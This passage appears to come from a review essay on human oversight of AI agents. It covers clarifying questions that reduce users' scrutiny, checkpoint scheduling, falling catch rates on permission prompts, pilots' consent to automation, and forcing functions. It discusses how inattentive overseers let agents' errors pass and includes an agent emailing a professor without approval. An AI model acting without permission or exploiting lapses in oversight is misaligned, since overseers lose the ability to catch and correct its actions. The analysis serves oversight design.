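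Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for less checking. Only 17% of participants agreed that the questions took extra effort, and people found the answers about equally demanding to evaluate whether or not they had answered questions first. Two multiple-choice questions are also far fewer than people will tolerate. Users of the shopping system in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) answered between 11 and 21 on average, although some gave up from fatigue or because the questions were irrelevant. A tired person would also presumably check the whole answer less carefully, not mainly the parts she had discussed.

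A sense of commitment is harder to rule out because the experiment did not measure it. A participant who has just chosen to fit the lock herself may not want to discover a problem with her choice.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the answers were better. They followed people's preferences in two parts out of three, so people had good reason to accept more of them. This may explain most of the rise in acceptance of correct answers, from 61% to 76%.

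Tailoring doesn't justify accepting the faulty answers, because a lock that arrives a week late is no use whoever fits it. But tailoring could have led participants to accept more faulty answers even if they didn't feel that the conversation was settled. Suppose a participant in the group without questions wants to fit the lock herself, but the answer recommends a fitter. She objects, perhaps rereads the paragraph while writing her request, and notices the missed deadline. An answer tailored to her preference wouldn't have given her that reason to reread it.

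*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) shows that tailoring an AI's arguments to the user can change decisions even when the recommendation stays the same. The 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their demographic details and values, using the same evidence in the same order. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and participants moved closer to the AI's ranking. They also felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy or its advice as better.

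As with clarifying questions, people went along with the system more, but their trust ratings hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues also had the AI match its manner of speaking to some people's personalities. Participants noticed, but the matching had no reliable effect on their rankings. The experiment can't show whether tailoring makes people miss mistakes, because the stocks had no correct order.

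### How to separate asking from tailoring

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of tailoring from that of the feeling of resolution. They think tailoring explains much of where the extra acceptance fell, and the feeling of resolution explains the general drop in effort. That is a reasonable guess, but tailoring alone might explain both. People who find that two paragraphs out of three suit them perfectly may well conclude that the whole plan needs less checking.

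Two more groups of participants would help show whether the tailoring or the exchange of questions and answers is responsible. One group would get a tailored answer without being asked anything, because their original request would already include their preferences ("I'd like to fit it myself"). The other would answer questions that had no effect on the answer. The first group should accept about as many faults as people who got real questions if tailoring is responsible, and the second group should do so if the exchange is.

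The useless questions could be about something that makes no visible difference, such as whether the door opens inwards, because people would notice if the assistant asked for their preference and then ignored it. Sham help can affect people's beliefs. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles, some of them believing that an adaptive AI was supporting them. No AI was involved, but the belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and the effect lasted after they had finished. But when Honeycutt and colleagues falsely told people that a face detector was learning from them, the claim made no detectable difference to trust.

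An easier test would be to wait until people in the group without questions had finished, then ask them which options they would have preferred. About half of their paragraphs should have matched those preferences by chance. If they missed more faults in the matching paragraphs than in the others, tailoring would be enough to explain the result.

Although real assistants ask and tailor together, the distinction matters because an assistant that remembers its user's preferences can tailor without asking. Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT has let users save "financial memories" since June 2026. If tailoring is what makes people check less, replacing the questions with memory would leave the problem in place and make it harder to see.

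### Satisfied users and friendly chatbots

Other research on clarifying questions has mostly studied whether people like them. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines a useful clarifying question as one that leads to higher satisfaction. The questions about locks and apartments would easily meet that definition, since participants rated their usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10, even though people accepted more faulty answers.

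An assistant's questions benefit users most in health advice, where people often don't know which details matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask about a person's symptoms and circumstances. In the study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both models. They found the one that asked questions more helpful, better tailored to their situation and more efficient. In an earlier round of interviews, 8 out of 10 people preferred an assistant that only asked questions for four turns before answering. One felt more confident because "it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

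That confidence may be deserved, since an assistant that knows more about a rash should give better advice about it. But Sayres and colleagues didn't plant errors or score the advice for accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether people became too confident. Conversations with the questioning model were longer (4.51 turns against 3.69), but people spent many more of their turns answering its questions. The extra length is therefore weak evidence that they were checking its advice, and it doesn't clearly conflict with the quick acceptance in the smart-lock experiment. The two models also had different screen layouts. People had no clear preference for which model to use next time.

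There is less evidence on trust and effort. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gyuyeon Jung and others in which clarifying questions could raise trust and confidence but also demanded more mental effort. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' own study reported neither higher trust in the assistant nor much effort. The difference in effort is not very surprising, since they were asked two multiple-choice questions with the trade-offs spelled out, which is about as easy as clarifying questions get.

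People may like an assistant's questions partly because asking them seems polite. A participant in one of the health interviews said it felt like having a real conversation with someone. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested a friendly manner by itself. In the study, 199 people were given six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. The chatbot was neutral with some people, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

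The friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people looked things up. That depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. But when the chatbot was wrong, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it.

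Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. But their estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, while the estimate for all answers together was smaller and also not significant. If the effect is real, friendliness probably makes people a little more likely to agree with an answer, whether it is right or wrong. That would resemble the experiment with clarifying questions, where people who had answered them had a higher threshold for objecting. In that experiment, too, the clearest change was in what people accepted. Their use of sources didn't change significantly (they opened at least one for 37% of answers after questions and 46% without).

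However, friendliness can't explain the whole effect of asking. A friendly manner affects how people judge the entire answer, but people were more forgiving of faults in the parts the assistant had asked about than elsewhere.

### Three untested remedies

Zheng and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the benefits of clarifying questions without the loss of scrutiny. They tested none of them.

An assistant could show which parts of its answer it tailored to the person, which requirements it checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. The researchers warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make matters worse. A label such as "deadline checked" carries a similar risk, because it gives the person another claim to take on trust, and the assistant that overlooked the bracket might well still attach it.

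The assistant could also check its own work more carefully wherever it has asked a question, since it knows which parts those are. This seems the most promising of the three options because it doesn't depend on the person's attention. It would work best if a separate model did the checking, since a model may miss its own mistakes. The check would also have to allow for mistakes by the user. In the 2020 shopping experiment, between 12% and 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, and a recommendation based on a mistaken answer would seem just as well tailored to the user as any other.

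Finally, the assistant could ask another question after giving its answer, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the person's deadline. Earlier experiments found that making people stop and think can reduce their reliance on bad advice, though people tend to dislike having to do so. Zheng and colleagues recommend saving such questions for points where a second look is worth the effort. None of those experiments tested people who had just told the assistant what they wanted and felt that it had listened.

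## When in a task should a system ask?

Suppose the coding agent guesses whether a discount applies before or after tax instead of asking, and gets it wrong. If the programmer notices at once, she loses a minute. If she notices after the agent has changed six files and written tests that confirm the wrong total, the agent has to redo most of the afternoon's work. Asking about every such choice would prevent this, but she would spend the afternoon answering questions. Researchers studying when to ask have mostly tried to balance rework against interruptions. Some of their answers are quite precise, but they usually assume that the person replying is paying attention.

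### Weighing a question against an interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and helped put meetings in their calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the person, or draft an appointment.

Each option has one value if the person wants the service and another if she doesn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option is its average value, weighted by how likely each case is:

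EU(option) = p × u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(option, unwanted)

The program picks the option with the highest expected utility. The values below are invented but follow the pattern Horvitz considers typical, in which a needless question is less annoying than a needless action, and asking before a welcome action is slightly worse than just taking it.

| | She wants it | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
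| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When p is 0.5, doing nothing is worth 0.6 on average and acting is worth 0.5. If the program asks, it can always do the right thing after hearing the answer, which would be worth 1.0 without the interruption. That is 0.4 more than the best guess. The interruption reduces the value by only 0.15 on average, so the program should ask. With these values, it should do nothing when p is below 0.22, ask when p is between 0.22 and 0.89, and act without asking when p is above 0.89.

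The thresholds change with the person's attention. If she is concentrating on something else and the value of a needless question drops to 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to 42–83%. The program then stays silent more often, but it also acts without asking more often, which a busy person probably wouldn't expect. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is also more disruptive when someone is absorbed in another task, and this moves the upper threshold back up.

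LookOut could also delay a question. Horvitz found that people took longer to turn to their calendar after reading a long message, so the program waited longer when they opened one. If nobody answered its question, it showed an apology and disappeared. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing or asking. Agents could make more use of such alternatives to asking. For example, an agent unsure about a tax rule could put it in a single setting that the programmer can switch later, so that an error would be easy to fix.

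The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, so an overconfident system will act when it should ask. The rule also considers one decision at a time, while a coding agent makes dozens, each of which depends on earlier ones.

### A model of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with many steps. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images, in 40 runs altogether. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work, and one said that if she had to check every step, she would "rather do it myself".

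In most runs, the person checked whether the result looked right once the agent finished. If it didn't, she went through the steps from the beginning until she found the first bad one. She then told the agent what to do instead, and the agent redid everything from that step on.

The researchers turned this into a formula for the expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Let C be the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain a fix and R the time to redo one step. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time to finish the task is:

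T(i, j) = C + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake is at step m) × [D(m − i) + F + R(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the system places all later checkpoints as well as possible, and is zero at the end of the task. The person always spends time C. If all is well, she carries on from step j. If the first mistake was at step m, she inspects the steps up to m, explains the fix, waits for the agent to redo steps m to j, and carries on from the last step known to be good.

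The formula defines V in terms of itself, so the program solves it backwards from the last step. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out F because somebody has to fix every mistake no matter when it is found, so F doesn't affect where the checkpoints should go.

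With only step 5 left, there is a 15% chance of a mistake. A mistake takes one unit to inspect and one to redo, and the step might then fail again, so the expected total is V = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V), or about 1.53. Repeating this calculation for each earlier step gives the best schedule, in which the person checks after step 2 and again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 2 went wrong, the agent starts again from there and the next check comes after step 3.

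| Checkpoints | Expected time (units) |
|---|---|
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| After every step | 9.0 |
| Only at the end | 9.7 |

The first two steps are the least reliable, and all the later steps depend on them, so they are worth checking before the agent continues. Checking only at the end works worst because the agent has just a 32% chance of getting all five steps right.

The same formula gives a rough rule for longer tasks. If all the costs are equal and each step goes wrong with a small probability e, the best gap between checkpoints is about 1/√e steps. An agent that fails on one step in ten should stop about every three steps, and one that fails on one step in a hundred should stop about every ten. If errors become a hundred times rarer, checkpoints should become only ten times rarer, so a designer who cuts checkpoints in proportion to errors will cut too many.

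### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university, using a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

People finished in 229 seconds on average with the checkpoints, compared with 265 without them, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping but only 7% for image editing. Most of it came from tasks with an early mistake, which took about 29% less time with checkpoints. Checkpoints made almost no difference to the time when the mistake came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late, since the earlier checks had found nothing.

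Afterwards, 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checkpoints and 15% preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted their work.

This is decent evidence that some checking along the way is better than none. It's much weaker evidence for the formula, because participants never tried another schedule, such as stopping halfway or every four steps, and the researchers compared other schedules only in simulations. Also, six of each person's seven runs contained a mistake, while the accuracy figures in the model imply that about a third of runs should have none. Extra checks only add time to those runs, so the average time saved in real use would probably be smaller.

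Time is also a poor measure of how serious some mistakes are. The model assumes the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, which isn't true of deleting the shop's table of orders. If the agent almost never makes this mistake, the formula may not place a checkpoint near it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. That seems essential for any agent that can change a live database.

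Another finding is a reason not to leave the schedule entirely to users. Participants considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often got it wrong. The model's schedule, which was based on the actual error rate, included more checks than they thought the task needed.

### When the overseer misses the mistake

The checkpoint model assumes that a person who checks will always notice an error, but in the researchers' own pilot, people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 runs. In two of those, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, people saw that the game had gone badly but did not identify where, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

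In this model, a missed mistake does more harm than a wasted check. Once a person approves a checkpoint, the model treats every earlier step as correct, and any later diagnosis starts from there. If the programmer approves the database work with the wrong tax rule in it, the system will never ask her to look at that part again. Checkpoints also made each confirmation 38% quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps, but this gives them less chance of noticing an old error.

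A careless overseer could also cause the system to overestimate the agent's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues propose that a deployed system should update its estimate of that accuracy by counting successes and failures as it runs. If it counts every uncorrected step as a success, unnoticed errors will raise the estimate. Suppose the agent gets one step in ten wrong and the overseer catches 17% of the errors. The system would record an error rate of 1.7%, and the rough rule above would widen the gap between checkpoints from about three steps to about eight. If the overseer caught only 5% of the errors, the gap would be about 14 steps. The least watchful overseers would thus receive the fewest requests to check. Planting an occasional known error would help prevent this, because the system could then estimate the catch rate and correct for it.

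### How selective does asking have to be?

Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate of 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more permission prompts. These rates allow a rough estimate of when it is better for a system to ask less.

Imagine one agent that asks about every action and another that asks about only a few. The first always asks about the dangerous command, but its overseer is down to a 5% catch rate. The second asks about the dangerous command with probability s, and its overseer still catches 17%. The selective agent does better if

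s × 0.17 > 0.05, or s > 0.29

So to match constant asking, the agent has to pick out the dangerous command only about 29% of the time. An agent that asked about one action in ten at random would fall short of that. Its overseer would stop 1.7% of dangerous commands, a third as many as with constant asking.

The calculation holds only if any action the agent doesn't ask about runs without another check, and the dangerous commands it picks out are as easy to recognise as the rest. More importantly, the prompts themselves must have caused the fall from 17% to 5%, which Anthropic's account doesn't establish. The 5% figure also applies only to the later part of long sessions, whereas the testers caught 13.6% overall.

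| Catch rate when the agent asks about everything | How often a selective agent must pick out the danger |
|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 29% |
| 11% (if prompts caused only half of the fall) | 65% |
| 13.6% (the average for all testers) | 80% |
| 17% (if prompts caused none of the fall) | 100% |

The 29% figure is therefore the most favourable case for selective asking. For an ordinary mix of short and long sessions, 80% is a fairer target. Even 80% might be too low, since nobody has shown that asking rarely keeps people at 17%. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who received 10 requests instead of 18 were no stricter about them.

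A good classifier can exceed even the 80% threshold, and Anthropic's reached 89%. If it had passed the commands it flagged to a person with a 17% catch rate, that person would have stopped about 15% of the total, three times as many as in the 5% case. Instead, it blocked every command it flagged. A system that can tell which actions deserve a question will often do more good by refusing them itself, and can save its questions for cases where it needs to know what the person wants.

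### Who chooses the moment?

So far the system has decided when to ask, but the person could decide instead. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared the two approaches in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*. They had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures, such as a house made of a pink triangle on top of a square. The teacher put two paper shapes on a table and told the robot whether they made a house.

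Each person taught the robot, Simon, in four sessions with different rules for when it asked questions. In one session it never asked anything. In another, it responded to every example by asking to see a particular new one. In a third, it asked only when the last example had taught it nothing or when most of the remaining examples would teach it nothing. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

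The robot, Simon, learned better in all three sessions with questions. Without them, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. The timing of the questions made no significant difference to Simon's learning, but the teachers felt least in control when it asked constantly. When they had to choose between inviting questions themselves and letting the robot decide when to ask, two-thirds preferred to invite them. The others preferred to leave it to the robot because that took less effort.

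The questions may also have improved the teachers' calibration. After the session without questions, people overestimated how much Simon had learned. After the other sessions, their estimates were closer to the truth but slightly too low, so they kept teaching after Simon had finished learning. For an overseer, checking too long would do less harm than stopping too early. But everyone did the session without questions first, and each session used a different picture, so practice or an easier picture could explain some of the improvement.

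One teacher said the session with constant questions was easy "because I didn't have to think". Cakmak and colleagues worry that teachers may stop keeping track of what a robot has learned if it directs the lesson. Still, people answered a larger share of the constant questions than of the rarer ones. The rarer questions were more often about something the robot had already learned, because it could ask to replace only one shape at a time and sometimes needed an uninformative step to reach a useful one. People noticed this and tended to ignore those questions.

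Even a useful question can come at an awkward point in the conversation. Learning systems usually ask about whatever they are least certain of, so they may jump from one subject to another. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that this makes the teacher slower and more prone to error, which can offset some of the benefit of asking the most informative question. They had 26 people teach a small humanoid robot that chose its questions to be informative, to follow smoothly from one another, or to balance both. The balanced approach was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how hard the teachers had to work. For a coding agent, this suggests asking about tax on discounts and tax on refunds together, even if the agent rates a question about the database as more urgent.

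The case for letting the system choose is stronger when the person has other work to do. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, had 12 people copy lists of words by hand while teaching a robot to sort cups by colour. The robot requested attention only when the teacher had not yet approved any action in that situation, and it always waited between requests. People copied 77.5% more than with an earlier version of the method, in which the robot did not ask for attention. The robot received about half as much feedback and performed no worse. However, with 12 people and 12 robot actions per session, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline.

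That robot's requests spared people from deciding when to look up, but users of today's agents often have to decide for themselves. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they do while an agent works. Ten often watched it to catch mistakes, though they mostly found its running commentary hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media, where they sometimes stayed longer than they meant to. Participants couldn't plan the wait because they didn't know whether it would last five seconds or an hour.

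A question causes little disruption if the programmer is waiting for the agent. If she has gone to answer email, the question interrupts her there, or the agent sits idle until she comes back. These are reasons to ask early, before she leaves. Another is the finding that checkpoints save the most time when the mistake comes early. But an agent has the least information about the task at the start, and it may not discover that refunds are a problem until it has read the refund code.

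The people Pu and colleagues interviewed didn't want pop-ups, even helpful ones. One expected to react with "don't tell me what to do". The researchers therefore built a side panel that listed decisions the agent had made without asking, which the user could read or ignore while the agent kept working. The sixteen people who tried it switched away from the task less, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported a higher mental workload. A panel like this could replace many clarifying questions about choices that are easy to reverse. It would be a poor replacement for a permission prompt, because the user might not read about an action such as deleting a table until the agent had already done it.

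### Just before the agent acts

People seem to care most about being asked before an agent does something that others will see and that can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and send messages. The students gave it five everyday jobs and then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

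One task was to email a professor, and the agent sent the message without showing it to the students first. Their wish to be asked for approval averaged 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. Trust was lowest here, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the others. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused first, in case there was something to add or leave out.

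High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. The students least wanted the agent to ask for approval when it checked which version of an assignment they should hand in, even though the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. The agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when someone is unhappy that an agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well.

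The students gave their ratings after the email had been sent, so the ratings partly reflect annoyance at what had just happened. They also rated the agent as less successful at the email (3.70 out of 5) than at the other tasks (4.30 or more), which could explain some of the loss of trust. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people cared more that it was irreversible or that a professor would read it.

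People who strongly want to approve an action before it happens may not check it carefully. The study didn't test whether the students would notice a mistake in a preview, such as the wrong professor's name. But an email preview should be much easier to check than a shell command, because an email is short and written in plain language, and the sender knows what she meant to say.

### How today's agents decide

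Anthropic's coding agent now stops itself more often than its users interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
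| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude chose to make these stops, so they probably exclude most permission prompts, which the software triggers by rule. Nearly half of the stops (the first and third rows together) were about what the user wanted. Claude asked for approval in only one in nine. The typical request from this agent therefore calls for the programmer's preference and gives her no particular reason to check the agent's work. In the smart-lock experiment, people who had answered questions of that kind let more faults through in the parts they had been asked about.

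Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. This fits Horvitz's rule that a system should ask more when it is less sure. But complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them, chosen at random, would show the same trend. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

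A system's questions matter more as tasks get harder because other oversight decreases. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones.

Developers' written guidance for their models also describes the trade-off without saying exactly when to ask. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Read together, these passages favour guessing when a mistake would be harmless and asking when it would change something in the world.

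Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith'sLLM-behaviour document and the company's main statement of how Claude should behave, also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe" and that too much caution has real downsides. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, and says rules make most sense where errors are severe enough that people need to predict what the model will do. By that reasoning, a question about tax is a matter for judgement, while stopping before an irreversible change to a live database is a good candidate for a rule.

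An agent's judgement about when to ask can be tested. A researcher could write some tasks that contain a real ambiguity and others that give all the necessary information, then count how often the agent asks in each. As with an overseer, this would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. A company with its own logs could also return to the point where the agent asked, rerun the task with the question removed, and see whether the agent would have guessed right. If it nearly always would have, the question interrupted the user for almost no benefit.

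## What form of request gets a considered answer?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may well be true. The agent usually proposes a plan before building anything, so changing it takes little work, and the standard replies make it easy to ask for changes. Users also see plans less often than prompts, so they have less chance to get used to plans, and a plan in ordinary English is easier to judge than a shell command.

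But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose people are exactly as careful with plans as with prompts, and object to any single decision 3% of the time. If a plan contains n independent decisions, they will object to at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 39% when n is about 16. The plan for the discount codes, with its new table, six changed files and tests, could easily contain 16 decisions, so the whole gap could arise without any difference in care.

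The two rates also measure slightly different things. A user who sends back a plan may like most of it and want the tax rule in a different file. Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected plans or how many of those plans were faulty, so the 39% isn't the share of faulty plans that users caught.

Anthropic could learn more by sorting the plans in its logs by length. If users reject one-step plans about as rarely as single actions, the amount of content explains most of the gap. If users still reject a third of one-step plans, the form or timing of plans probably matters, though one-step plans may differ from prompts in other ways. A better test would be to plant the same bad step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others.

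### Pilots who had to give consent

Aviation researchers studied requests for approval long before coding agents existed. Under "management by consent", a plane's automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under "management by exception", it can act on its own, and the pilot steps in if something is wrong. Claude Code's Manual mode is a kind of management by consent.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic controllers' instructions on matters such as altitude and route. Every descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation go ahead. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and so allowed actions they should have stopped.

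Some descents contained goal conflicts, in which the instruction itself is wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the plane. A pilot may also be able to follow a clearance, but only by breaking a regulation or another restriction on the flight. Other descents contained implementation conflicts, in which the instruction is fine but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way.

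Pilots did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how this can happen. A controller moves a plane to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer. The computer can't ask whether the rest of the descent still applies. Because its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, it deletes the stored altitude limits, which the controller still expects the plane to obey.

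Olson's explanation is that pilots look at their instruments to confirm what they expect. A pilot who has just changed the runway checks that the new one is there and has no particular reason to look for missing altitude limits. A programmer would have the same difficulty if she approved a command that added a discount column but also deleted an old one. Reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help her if it mentioned only the new column.

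The experiment also compared graphic displays with text, but its clearest finding about displays concerns layout. According to Olson, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page needed to detect one of the errors still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. He recommends graphics when a pilot has to combine several values, such as to judge a descent path, but bases this on other research. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, also sent pilots unacceptable clearances to see whether they noticed. Pilots had a lower workload when a route was shown on the map display than when it was given as text or speech. This favours graphics, although a lower workload doesn't guarantee that people catch more errors.

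How pilots gave their consent also mattered. Pilots whose system loaded each clearance into the flight computer automatically knew less about the plane's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the plane unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or looked for the wrong problem, such as a faulty autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand may have made the other pilots compare it with the plane's current altitude. A coding agent could similarly ask the programmer to type the name of the database she wants to change, although with enough repetition she could probably learn to do that without thinking too.

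Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller would question fewer instructions, but the effect of distrust is surprising, since distrusting the automation ought to make a pilot more watchful. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted it also understood it less, and so were less able to predict what it would do. Whatever the reason, this is some evidence against trying to make overseers vigilant simply by lowering their trust.

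In a separate survey, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task wasn't critical. Pilots are therefore more willing to give up consent under time pressure, which seems fairly sensible because time pressure also makes their consent less reliable. However, the simulator experiment tested only management by consent, so it can't show that pilots would have caught more conflicts under management by exception.

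### What different questions demand of people

A machine can ask for kinds of feedback other than approval of an action. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question, using Simon, the robot from the earlier experiment on when to ask. Eighteen people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink by moving its arm through each action twice. Simon then asked two questions about each skill.

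For the cereal, Simon poured in a particular way and asked whether that was right. For the salt, it put its hand in a new starting position and asked the person to demonstrate the action from there. For the drink, it asked which features of the movement mattered, such as whether the bottle had to start at a certain angle.

People took an average of 3.3 seconds to say whether the pouring was right, 7.2 seconds to answer about features (4.1 seconds excluding those who needed to hear the question again) and 24.1 seconds to give a demonstration. Seventeen of the 18 people gave a plain "yes" or "no" about the cereal. One person who had said yes wrote in the questionnaire that this way of pouring would work only with a full box, but had not told Simon.

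A permission prompt can lose information in the same way. If the programmer means "yes, but only on the test copy", a "yes" button records broader permission than she meant to give.

Thirteen of the 18 people thought the questions about features were the smartest. One said the cereal question had an obvious answer, but the drink question "actually made me think". Yet 15 people also answered the feature questions with a plain yes or no. So a yes-or-no question can require thought if it asks about a general rule. The evidence is thin, since each kind of question always went with the same skill. The researchers also measured how long people took and what they thought of the questions, not how carefully they answered.

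The table applies these forms to the discount codes. It also includes a choice between options and an open question, which Simon didn't ask.

| Form | Example | What a good answer takes | What a hasty answer can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Run this database change? | Knowing everything the change does | A condition, such as "only on the test copy" |
| Choice | Discount before tax or after? | Understanding how the options differ | That the right option isn't there |
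| Open question | How should refunds work? | Remembering the rule and explaining it | Exceptions she forgot |
| Demonstration | Work out the refund for this order | Doing the calculation | That other orders need a different method |
| Feature | Does the customer's country matter? | Thinking about the rule in general | That it matters only sometimes |

The demonstration takes the most work, but unlike the others, it can reveal a mistake that the programmer wasn't looking for. If she works out a refund by hand, the agent can compare her answer with what its code produces. A difference would mean the code has a mistake, provided that her arithmetic is right.

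Cakmak and Thomaz also had 12 people learn tasks from recorded demonstrations and ask the questions themselves, about 41 each. Of these questions, 82% were about features of the task and 81% were yes-or-no questions, so people seem to find that combination natural. Some ended in "right?", which showed that the person strongly expected a yes. A designer who wants a considered answer should probably avoid that wording in a permission prompt.

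### Making people think before they accept advice

Some interfaces interrupt people to make them reason about a decision. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In medicine, they include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute, similar in taste, for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient. Some participants saw its advice immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

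| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picked the same wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Person picked the right one | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing helped a good deal, but people would still have done much better on these questions without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly.

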